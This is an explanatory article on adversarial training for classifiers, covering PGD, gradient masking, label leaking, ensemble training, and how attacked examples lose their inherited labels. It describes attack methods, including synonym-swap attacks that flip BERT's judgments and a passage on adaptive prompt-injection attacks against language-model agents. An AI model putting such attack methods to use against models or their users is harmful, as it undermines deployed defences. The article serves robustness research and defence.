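# Adversarial training on examples generated against a defended model, with a distance cutoff to protect their labels

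## Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or constructed so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output although the correct output is clear. In adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, developers generate such inputs against their own model, pair each one with the correct output, and train the model on them. The model may be an ordinary one or a defended one, which earlier training has already made more resistant to attack.

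People seldom check the generated inputs individually. Each one starts from an ordinary, correctly labelled input (the seed input) and keeps that input's label (the inherited label). The further an example has moved from its seed, the less reason there is to trust this label, so developers often discard examples beyond a set distance (the distance cutoff).

### Classifiers, losses and attacks

Most of the theory concerns classifiers. A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one category from a fixed list, and the correct category is the input's label. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a survey of security in machine learning, describes training as adjusting a model's parameters (in a neural network, its weights) to reduce the gap between its predictions and the labels in the training data.

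The loss measures this gap. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the score that the model gives to the correct label. A score of 0.9 produces a loss of about 0.11, and a score of 0.1 a loss of about 2.3. Training lowers the average loss, but Papernot and colleagues point out that an average can hide rare failures. A model may be badly wrong on inputs that almost never occur in the data, which are the inputs attackers look for, and still score very well on a test set.

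An attack is a procedure for finding adversarial examples. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows two photographs of a bagel that look identical to a person. The second contains a small added pattern, and a neural network classifies it as a piano. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives the image any label other than "bagel", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the label the attacker chose in advance, such as "piano". In the white-box setting the attacker has the model's weights, and in the black-box setting the attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs.

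Every edit to text swaps one visible word or character for another, so text has no equivalent of an invisible change. In a typical example from *TextDecepter* (2020), the language model BERT had correctly classified a film review as negative. The attack replaced "sad" with "bleak" and "poor" with "flawed", and BERT's answer flipped to positive. The new wording is clumsy ("i became very bleak"), but the review is still plainly a complaint.

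In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) set three conditions for a valid adversarial text: people give it the same label as the original, it has the same meaning, and it reads naturally. Their attack deletes words one at a time to find those that matter most to the prediction, then tries synonyms for them until the model's prediction changes. On a set of short film reviews, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by replacing about one word in six.

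### Distance and the epsilon-ball

A digital image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and most papers scale them to lie between 0 and 1. For example, a toy image of three values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), might be altered to (0.53, 0.20, 0.76). The changes are 0.03, 0 and −0.04. The l-infinity distance is the largest single change, ignoring its sign, which here is 0.04. The l2 distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which here is √(0.0009 + 0 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

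On real images, the common l-infinity and l2 limits each permit changes that the other forbids, so training under one leaves out inputs that the other allows. CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes and the usual test bed for this work, has 3,072 values per image. Researchers commonly allow an l-infinity change of 8/255 (about 0.031) or an l2 change of 0.5. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 limit. Moving a single value by 0.5 stays within the l2 limit but is about sixteen times the l-infinity limit.

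The epsilon-ball of a seed input is the set of all inputs within a distance ε (epsilon) of it. The ball is round under l2 and a box under l-infinity, where each value may change by up to ε independently of the others. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the label should hold inside a small enough ball because an 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes. At a radius of 8/255, eight times that threshold, the case for keeping the seed's label depends on how the images look to people.

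### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of adversarial training as one problem nested inside another, a form that most later work has kept:

$$W(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \, W(\theta, x, y)$$

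The first line is the inner problem, where W is the largest loss that an attacker can cause on one input. The seed input is x, its label is y, and δ (delta) is the perturbation that the attacker adds to x. S is the set of allowed perturbations; for an l-infinity ball, it contains every δ whose largest entry is at most ε in absolute value. L(θ, x+δ, y) is the loss of a model with weights θ (theta) on the perturbed input, measured against the label y. An attack searches S for the δ that maximizes this loss. The second line is the outer problem, where E is the expected value, or average, over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data distribution D. Training searches for the weights θ that minimize the average W.

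If training could drive the formula's value close to zero, no perturbation in S would fool the model, whatever method an attacker used to find it. This guarantee would not cover perturbations outside S. The formula also gives the perturbed input the original label y, however δ changes x.

### One step of projected gradient descent

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps and never leaves the ball:

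$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left( x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y) \right) \right)$$

Here x^t is the example after t steps, α (alpha) is the step size, and ∇ₓL is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise as each input value increases. Π is projection, which moves any point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it.

In the toy example, the seed is again (0.50, 0.20, 0.80), with ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01, and earlier steps have reached (0.525, 0.19, 0.80).

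1. Compute the gradient at the current point. Say it is (2.1, −0.4, 0.7). Keep only the signs: (+, −, +).
2. Move each value by 0.01 in the direction of its sign, which gives (0.535, 0.18, 0.81).
3. Project. The ball allows the first value to lie between 0.47 and 0.53, so 0.535 goes back to 0.53. The other two are within their limits and stay put.

The new example is (0.53, 0.18, 0.81), and the next step starts from there. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues started from a random point in the ball and took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Seven such steps could move a value 14 units from its starting point, so the projection is needed to keep it within 8 units of the original value.

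Mądry and colleagues then updated the weights by ordinary training on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the function is smooth and the maximum is found exactly. Neither condition holds for neural networks, so the researchers relied on the observation that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. Seven attack steps require seven extra gradient calculations before each weight update, so training takes roughly eight times as long. How often to generate new examples, and against which version of the model, is a separate choice.

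### Early history

Attacks using adversarial examples predate deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early ones to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the name "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest l2 change that would make a network output a chosen wrong label, and produced a set of barely altered photographs that the image classifier AlexNet all labelled "ostrich". They also tried the first version of adversarial training, mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, this brought a small network's test error on ordinary digits below 1.2%, against 1.6% with a standard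 penalty on large weights. The gain appeared only when they perturbed the network's internal layers as well as its input, and the search was too slow for routine use.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which generates adversarial examples with much less computation. It takes one step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, which is PGD with a single large step. They trained on an even mix of clean and attacked digits, and the error rate on digits attacked this way fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

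That result held against the same one-step attack that supplied the training examples. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues found that at larger radii, networks trained on one-step examples overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD. Training on PGD examples gave resistance to PGD and to the other attacks they tried. One-step training has since improved. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a one-step method that comes close to multi-step training with a fraction of the computation, though half of its runs collapsed without an added safeguard.

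### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a given attack, which must be stated because the figure depends on it. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy at ε = 8 was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Any such figure is an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack within the same ε.

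Attack success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which the attack makes the model fail. The twenty-step attack had a success rate of about 48% on images that the model got right before the attack.

Measured robustness depends just as much on how the tester chose the attack inputs. A static attack set is fixed in advance, without regard to the model under test. An adaptive attack optimises its inputs against that model with its defence in place; *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker must build it after the defence is final and with knowledge of how the defence works. Mądry and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 model on seven-step PGD images made against an ordinarily trained copy of the network, and its accuracy was 86.0%, slightly below its accuracy on clean images. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when they made the images against the defended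 model itself.

A defence may still be breakable after its developers have tried to test it adaptively. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen such published defences. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that testers have to tailor the attack to each defence by hand.

The same gap appears in language-model agents, which read web pages and emails and use tools for a user. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tested defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent retrieves. On one small model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some of that difference may come from the test cases,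 since the static figure covers 420 cases and the adaptive figure covers only 40, all already known to be vulnerable.

For images, most researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks that generates new inputs against each model but follows a fixed recipe. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 defended models with ordinary ones, reports that the best CIFAR-10 model has an accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack, with l-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, and 93.6% on unperturbed images. On unperturbed images, defended models in this category were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

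### Two open questions

Adversarial training assumes that an example keeps its correct label after it is perturbed. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the method to a learner that asks for labels on new points and gets them from a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points", which is safe only while the new points stay close to the originals. Mądry and colleagues give the extreme case, in which an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 on a 0 to 1 scale can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A model can learn nothing from that grey image if it is labelled "cat" in one example and "truck" in another. In real training sets, labels become wrong at much smaller changes, and the errors are harder to see.

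The min-max objective does not guarantee robustness to perturbations outside S. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that adversarial training has held up under adaptive testing but does not carry over from one threat model (a statement of which changes an attacker may make) to another. There is some evidence that robustness can carry over. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, trained only on l-infinity perturbations, kept good accuracy under l2 perturbations as large as 4.5. At that size, though, the altered digits could confuse a person too, and the correct label is no longer obvious.

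## Generating examples against a model and retraining on them

Adversarial training alternates between generating examples against a model and retraining the model on them. How often developers generate new examples makes a large difference, because a model can resist nearly every example in its training data and still fail on most of the next ones generated against it.

### The steps of the loop

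1. Choose seed inputs from the labelled training data.
2. Attack the current model, starting from each seed.
3. Keep the successes, meaning the altered inputs that the model gets wrong.
4. Label each one, usually with the inherited label.
5. Discard examples whose label may no longer be true, using a distance cutoff or a validator (a person or model that checks each example directly).
6. Mix the remaining examples with clean data, so that the model stays accurate on ordinary inputs.
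7. Retrain the model on the mixture, usually starting from its current weights.
8. Go back to step 2 with the retrained model.

Some developers skip step 3 and train on every attacked image, whether or not the model got it wrong, as Mądry and colleagues did. Keeping only the successful attacks makes each batch harder, but it also collects mislabelled images. If an attack turns a handwritten 3 into something that people read as an 8, a good classifier answers 8, but the inherited label is still 3, so the loop counts the correct answer as a successful attack.

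Developers can generate examples once against the undefended model and retrain on that fixed batch, generate a new batch against each retrained version over several rounds, or generate new examples at every training step.

### One fixed batch

Retraining on a fixed batch of examples takes the least computation, because developers can run the attack once and store the results. In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts tissue images into cancerous and non-cancerous. They attacked the original network, added the examples to its training data and retrained its final layers. The new network resisted 90% of the known examples, and its accuracy on unmodified images fell from 85.1% to 84.3%. The researchers call adversarial training a "never-ending defense"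 and report that they could still make new examples against the retrained network without much difficulty, though they give no success rate.

Training on a fixed batch can leave a model more vulnerable than no defence at all. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained models on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their attack could shift six numerical fields, such as age and weekly hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They measured balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across the two classes, for which random guessing gives 50%. Under attack, an undefended logistic regression scored 64.12%, and the attack success rate was 14.33%. Training on fresh examples raised balanced accuracy to 71.88% and cut the attack success rate to 2.37%. Training on a fixed batch made against the undefended model lowered balanced accuracy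 to 29.58% and raised the attack success rate to 46.80%.

The mathematics of logistic regression suggests why the score fell below 50%. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability p that the label y is 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = (p - y)\, w$$

where w is the list of weights. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the gradient points along −w for every example labelled 1 and along +w for every example labelled 0. An attack that follows the gradient's sign therefore moves all the examples labelled 1 by the same amount in the same direction, and all the examples labelled 0 by the exact opposite.

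Suppose the first feature has a positive weight and is on average 0.4 higher among examples labelled 1. An attack of size 0.3 lowers it by 0.3 in those examples and raises it by 0.3 in the others, so in the attacked batch it is 0.2 lower among examples labelled 1. Retraining on this batch alone pushes the weight towards a negative value, even though higher values of the feature indicate label 1. A new attack of the same size on the original examples, made against the new weight, raises the feature in examples labelled 1 and lowers it in the rest. The feature is now 1.0 higher among examples labelled 1, and the retrained model treats higher values as evidence for label 0.

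Neural networks are not linear, so their attacked examples do not all shift in one direction. A fixed batch still fails because its examples fit one set of weights, and retraining changes the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) measured how closely examples fit the model they were made for, using four classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Images that fooled one classifier after a single-step attack also fooled another 47% to 59% of the time. The strongest multi-step attack fooled its own target on more than 99% of images, but those images fooled another classifier only 9% to 15% of the time. These classifiers were trained separately, and a network before and after retraining has more in common, but the result still suggests that examples from the strongest attacks stop working soonest after retraining.

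### New batches in rounds

Working in rounds requires one attack and one retraining per round, which suits slow sources of examples, including people. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), crowdworkers wrote offensive messages that a classifier failed to flag. The researchers collected three rounds of 1,000 examples and trained each new model on all the examples so far and an existing dataset of toxic comments.

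Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran a much longer comparison in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Workers read a paragraph and wrote sentences that either followed from it or did not, and a language model had to tell which. One group wrote without any model, a second tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third tried to fool a model retrained after every round on everything the group had written. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds. At least three other workers labelled each sentence without seeing the writer's answer, so no labels were inherited. The researchers kept a sentence only if all three agreed or, after two more opinions, four out of five did.

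The share of sentences that fooled the unchanging model stayed roughly constant, while the share that fooled the retrained model fell over the rounds. Finally, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the starting model on each group's data and tested each copy on 1,000 questions that specialists had written without a model, minus a few ambiguous ones. The copy trained on the retrained-model group's data was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the copy trained on data written without a model. The copy trained on the unchanging-model group's data scored between the two. People scored 93.2%.

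The gain appeared only after the first four rounds, during which ordinary data gave the best accuracy. Each adversarial sentence also cost about twice as much to collect and check. The gain did not carry over to two outside test sets, where the models from all three groups did about as well as the model trained without any of the new data.

### Forgetting between rounds

Retraining a model on new adversarial examples can make it fail on examples it learned to handle in earlier rounds. Each round changes the same weights, and if the earlier examples are left out of the training data, the loss does not penalise new mistakes on them.

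In *Hardening Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Cascades*, Vijaykeerthy, Suri and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers against four attacks in turn. Each stage started from the previous stage's weights and used the next attack against the current model. They report, without giving figures, that the final model was not reliably robust to the earliest attacks. To fix this, they made 80% of each stage's examples with the new attack and 20% with all the previous ones.

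Wallace and colleagues kept old examples instead of rerunning old attacks. Stored examples retrain the model on inputs that fooled an earlier version. Rerunning an old attack produces new inputs that fit the current weights, so it also tests whether the model still resists the method. This takes more work, since someone has to run every old attack in every round.

On CIFAR-10, the cascade's error rate was 62.5% under PGD and between 10.6% and 23.9% under the other three attacks. Each rate was slightly lower than that of a model hardened against that attack alone. The single-attack models did badly under other attacks. For example, the one trained on the fast gradient sign method had an error rate of 95.1% under PGD, compared with 97.2% for an undefended model.

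Much of the cascade's resistance depended on how long the attacks ran. One of the four, an elastic-net attack that penalises large changes, originally made a single search of five iterations on CIFAR-10. When Vijaykeerthy and colleagues doubled both the number of searches and the iterations in each, for at most 20 iterations in total, the cascade's error rate under that attack rose from 23.9% to 93.9%. The attack has no fixed distance limit, so the longer search may also have made larger changes. Still, the cascade failed against a search of at most 20 iterations, so it had mostly learned to withstand a shorter one.

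### Fresh examples at every step

Regenerating examples at every training step keeps them from going stale, because each one is generated against the current weights. How much this slows training depends on the attack. A multi-step attack such as PGD slows it severalfold, and *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation* (2018) says this approach is hard to extend to large networks because training takes longer.

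Kurakin and colleagues avoided most of the cost with a single-step attack. In every batch of 32 ImageNet photographs, they replaced 16 with versions attacked at that moment, and minimised a weighted average:

$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{attacked}} L(\theta, x_i^{\text{adv}}, y_i)\right)$$

Here m is the batch size, k is the number of attacked images, and λ is the weight of each attacked image relative to a clean one. With m = 32, k = 16 and λ = 0.3, the attacked half of the batch gets about 23% of the total weight in the loss. They also drew ε at random for each image, because a network trained at a single ε became robust only at that ε.

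Adversarial training raised accuracy against single-step attacks from 29.5% to 73.9% when pixels could change by up to 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and it lowered accuracy on clean photographs by less than one percentage point. Against a multi-step attack of the same size, the adversarially trained network classified 1.5% of photographs correctly and the ordinary one 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues found no benefit from training on multi-step examples in 2016, and they suspected that such training needed much larger networks.

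Training on fresh examples is not enough to make a network robust if the attack that generates them is weak. Two known faults, label leaking and gradient masking, explain how the network can still score well on those examples.

### Label leaking

Label leaking happens when an attack puts a clue to an example's label, which is itself correct, into the image.

Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with the fast gradient sign method and found that the attack made photographs easier to classify. At a perturbation of 16, the network classified 87.0% of attacked photographs correctly, but only 76.6% of clean ones.

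The cause is the same as with a fixed batch in logistic regression. The fast gradient sign method uses the true label to compute the perturbation, so the pattern it adds varies predictably with the class, and a network can learn to infer the label from that pattern. Kurakin and colleagues say that a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an image attacked using the true label but misclassifies the same image attacked without it.

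Kurakin and colleagues trained another network with an attack that ignores the true label and steps towards the class that the network considers least likely. Its accuracy was 72.0% on attacked photographs and 77.3% on clean ones, so attacks lowered accuracy, as they normally do. Multi-step attacks also removed label leaking, presumably because their perturbations are harder to predict. They then rechecked the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. That was too few to notice, since the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

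Withholding the true label from the attack may not fully solve the problem. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) also reports higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones in networks whose training examples came from an attack without true labels. After single-step training, the gradient at a clean image was a poor guide to the gradient a short distance away, and at some small distances the two were slightly opposed. A step along the first gradient could then lower the loss. On this account, the higher accuracy comes from the shape of the network's loss surface, which misdirects the attack, rather than from a clue in the image.

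### Gradient masking

That second explanation is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop pointing towards its real weaknesses. The training formula leaves room for it. In theory, training minimises the largest loss in the ball. In practice it minimises the loss at whatever point the attack returns:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \; L\big(\theta,\; x + \delta_{\theta}(x,y),\; y\big)$$

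The perturbation δ now has the subscript θ because the attack computes it from the model's own weights. Training can lower this quantity by making the model correct throughout the ball, or by changing the weights so that the attack returns a harmless δ.

Suppose an input has a single value, 0.50, which an attacker may move anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60. The loss is 0.1 at 0.50, 0.05 at 0.60 and 2.0 at 0.40, so the attacker should lower the value. If training creates a small ripple in the loss around 0.50, the gradient there can be positive. A single-step attack then jumps to 0.60, where the loss is 0.05, and the model appears robust on this example. An attack that starts at 0.47, outside the ripple, follows the gradient down to 0.40 and succeeds.

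In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed that single-step adversarial training on ImageNet produces this kind of solution. They compared the loss from a single-step attack with the highest loss they could find. The single-step attack reached 19% of that maximum on an ordinary Inception v3 network and 7% after single-step adversarial training. On two of their MNIST networks, the figure fell to 0%.

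Adding a small random step before the attack, to get away from the ripple in the loss before computing the gradient, raised the hardened network's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps raised it only to 58.3%, so a random direction was a better first step than the network's own gradient. Images made against other networks also caused more errors (up to 40.8%) than single-step images made against the hardened network itself, although an attacker who knows a model's weights should normally do better than one who does not.

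*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Each new version of the model in a retraining loop could also mask its gradients, so the paper's rule that testers must build a new adaptive attack after any change to a defence applies to every round.

### Borrowing examples from other models

The network can weaken the attack because the attack uses the network's own gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues removed this dependence for part of the training data. In ensemble adversarial training, each batch takes its attacked images either from the network in training or from one of a few already trained networks with fixed weights. Changing the new network's weights can't weaken images that came from another network, so it can lower its loss on them only by classifying them correctly.

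The borrowed examples are in effect a fixed set, mixed with fresh examples made at every step. Developers can compute them in advance, so each training batch takes less computation on average than in ordinary adversarial training. But the networks needed longer to train, and one design took about 280 passes through the data instead of 187.

The table gives error rates for a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, with pixel changes of up to 16. The last column is the highest error rate over a set of attacks made on networks not used in training.

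| Source of attacked training images | Clean images | Single-step attack on the network itself | Worst attack made on other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| The network itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| The network itself and others | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Borrowing cut the worst error on transferred images by 7.5 percentage points, and the attacks in the last two columns now do about equally well. The single-step attack also became a better measure of the network's weakness, reaching 14% of the maximum loss instead of 8%. But the network did slightly worse on clean images and on single-step attacks against itself.

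The same network came first among 70 defences in the opening round of a 2017 competition, with an average accuracy of 95.3% over all the submitted attacks. The images were deliberately easy, and the network scored 97.9% on the clean versions. Most final entries built on it after its public release. Worst-case accuracy was much lower than average accuracy. One defence that randomly altered images before passing them to this network kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack, while the overall winner fell to 11.8% against some.

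Ensemble training did not make networks robust to attackers who know their weights. Under multi-step and random-start attacks, their error rates were about the same as after ordinary single-step training. Better transferable attacks developed later also significantly reduced their accuracy. Ensemble training fixed a defect in single-step training, but it did not provide the robustness that training on multi-step examples gives within the perturbation ball used in training.

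### A generator that adapts in every round

The attacks described so far alter an existing input. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019) instead trained a generator network to produce adversarial images from scratch, and retrained the generator against each new version of the classifier.

They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. Training the two networks against each other makes the images more realistic. This generator also takes a class as input, so asking for a 3 should produce an image of a 3. There is no seed input, and the requested class serves as the image's label.

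Dunn and colleagues turned the generator into an attacker by adding a second term to its loss that rewards images the classifier gets wrong. When they trained for realism and deception together from the start, the gradients for the two goals ended up pointing in nearly opposite directions. In some runs almost every image fooled the classifier, but the images were noticeably unrealistic, and the researchers warned that the correct label might change. They therefore trained the generator for realism first, then applied the deceptive term in only a set share of the tuning steps, called the attack rate. A higher attack rate produces more images that fool the classifier but makes the images less realistic.

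The retraining experiment used MNIST digits and the classifier design of Mądry and colleagues. Each round had three steps:

1. Reset the generator to its realistic starting state and tune it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps.
2. Generate 80,000 images and add them to the pool of all the images from earlier rounds.
3. Train the classifier on the whole pool, 30 times over, until it gets almost every image right.

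In the first few rounds, tuning the generator raised the share of its images that fooled the classifier to over 80%. After 30 rounds, the pool held about 2.4 million generated images and the classifier classified nearly all of them correctly, but a newly tuned generator could still fool it more than 80% of the time. The classifier had not forgotten the earlier rounds, since the pool kept every image, but the generator kept finding new images that fooled it.

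Dunn and colleagues compared their attack with an earlier one by Song and colleagues, which leaves the generator unchanged and searches its outputs for images that fool the classifier. Adversarial training quickly defeated the earlier attack. Dunn and colleagues also found that, excluding one classifier that was easy to fool, images tuned against one classifier fooled another between 1.3% and 47.6% of the time. Both results suggest that their attack keeps working because it is retuned.

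The figure of over 80% counts every image on which the classifier disagreed with the requested class, including any that no longer looked like the requested digit. Dunn and colleagues tested for such images separately by asking crowdworkers to label images that had fooled a classifier. The crowdworkers agreed with the requested class 80% of the time for images tuned against a provably robust classifier, and 90% of the time for images tuned against an ordinary one. (For 94.2% of test digits, the robust classifier is proven to keep its correct answer under any l-infinity change of up to 0.1.) The robust classifier was harder to fool with a clear digit, so a larger share of the apparent successes against it no longer matched their labels.

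Selecting images that fool a classifier concentrates bad labels. Dunn and colleagues took the generator before any deceptive tuning and looked at the few images that the robust classifier got "wrong". People agreed with the requested class on only 66% of them. In many of these cases, the generator had drawn the wrong digit.

If the 80% agreement rate also held in the retraining experiment, about 64% of the new images after 30 rounds would be real mistakes by the classifier, which is still a clear failure of the defence. The true figure could be lower, because the researchers checked labels only for images made against fixed classifiers, mostly at an attack rate of 0.1. The retraining experiment used 0.4, which favours fooling the classifier over keeping the images realistic. Some of the unchecked images added to the pool probably taught the classifier wrong answers, which may have made it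 easier to fool in the next round.

The lack of a distance limit probably contributed too. Dunn and colleagues suggest that an unrestricted generator is unlikely to "run out" of new kinds of image. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which has the same design, offers some support for this. It trained on fresh examples inside an l-infinity ball and became robust there. The ball confines the attacker to one region around each digit, which training can eventually cover, while the space of all images that people would read as a 3 is far larger.

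But the lack of a distance limit was not enough by itself, because the method of Song and colleagues had no limit either, and retraining stopped it. The attack that survived retraining had no distance limit and also used a generator that adapted to each new classifier. Dunn and colleagues did not test a retuned generator under a distance limit, so we can't separate the two effects from their experiment.

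A distance cutoff would have removed many of these images, both good and bad. Dunn and colleagues picked ten generated digits that looked like the training data and measured the l-infinity distance from each to every training image. The smallest distance was 0.838. A typical limit for MNIST is 0.1, and the difference between black and white is 1. The usual cutoffs, measured from the nearest training image, would have discarded all ten digits.

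## How a generated example loses its label

Developers give each attacked image its seed's label because they cannot stop training to have people inspect every one. That label is correct only if the perturbation did not change the image's true class, and the attack does not check this.

A classifier divides possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and people would divide them differently. The attack uses the model's gradients to search for the edge of the model's region, but the gradients contain no information about where people would stop seeing, for example, a horse. Whether the inherited label stays true therefore depends on whether the example reaches the model's edge or the human one first as it moves away from its seed.

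### Unchanged, ambiguous or changed

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) sort the inputs in an epsilon-ball by the label a person would probably give them. Some keep the seed's label and some get a different one. Others have no clear label, and the researchers require no particular answer for those.

Attacks on the same image can make its label ambiguous or wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked a CIFAR-10 image of a horse in two ways. A ten-step PGD attack, the kind developers use in training, produced an image that people could read as a horse, a dog or something in between. AutoAttack, which is stronger, produced one that people no longer called a horse. Both attacks stayed within the usual l-infinity limit of 8/255.

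If a generated image keeps its original class, training on it corrects a real mistake. If the image has become ambiguous, the cross-entropy loss still pushes the model towards full confidence in one class. If the class has changed, training penalises the model for answering correctly.

The conflict grows with the radius. Addepalli and colleagues show a frog that looks partly like a deer after a change of 16/255, although training still requires the answer "frog". They compared models trained at 8/255 and at 16/255 on CIFAR-10. With the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, the larger radius lowered clean accuracy from 81.12% to 64.93% but raised accuracy under one strong attack at 16/255 from 15.77% to 26.73%. With TRADES, a variant that penalises any difference between the model's predictions on clean and attacked images, training at 16/255 lowered both clean accuracy, from 80.53% to 75.30%,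 and accuracy under the same attack, from 19.27% to 10.10%. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the drops to the conflicting labels. However, a larger ball is harder to fit even when every label in it is right, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the labels.

A model's failure on an example is weak evidence that the label is wrong. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, attacked CIFAR-10 models trained by four different methods. More than 80% of the test images fooled either all four models or none, and up to 40% of the attacked images fooled all four. The researchers conclude that requiring the seed's class for such images may be too strict, and they add a "dummy" class for each real class to hold them. But they did not ask people what the images showed. The four models had the same architecture and training data, so they could easily share a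 weakness on images that people find clear.

### Label noise when every seed label is right

Label noise is the share of training examples whose assigned label differs from the true one. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that adversarial training has label noise even if annotators labeled every seed correctly. They treat the true label of an image as a set of probabilities, one for each class, because some images are unclear. An attack can shift these probabilities without changing which class is most likely.

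Suppose that a thousand near-identical photographs all certainly show horses, and an attack changes each one so that its true label has a 90% probability of being "horse" and a 10% probability of being "dog". If we drew a true label for each photograph from those probabilities, about 100 would be "dog". All thousand inherit the label "horse", so about 10% of the labels are wrong. A careful person would still call each photograph a horse. Label noise in this sense includes small losses of clarity that checking individual images would miss.

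The general argument begins with an ideal classifier, one that outputs the true probabilities.

1. An attack on this classifier follows its gradient, which leads straight to inputs where the true probability of the seed's class is lower.
2. The inherited label ignores the drop. This leaves a gap between the label probabilities that the training data imply and the true ones. Dong and colleagues measure the gap by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of probabilities. For the horses it is half of 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.1.
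3. The average gap sets a floor under the share of wrong labels, apart from sampling error.

Putting these steps together gives the lower bound:

$$p_e \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left[(1-q)\,\frac{m}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon M}{2}\right] - s$$

p_e is the label noise and ε is the radius of the ball. The data quality q is the average true probability of the seeds' own labels, so it equals 1 if every seed is perfectly clear. L limits how fast the true probability can change, and m and M are that probability's smallest and largest curvature inside the ball. The last term, s, accounts for sampling error and shrinks as the training set grows.

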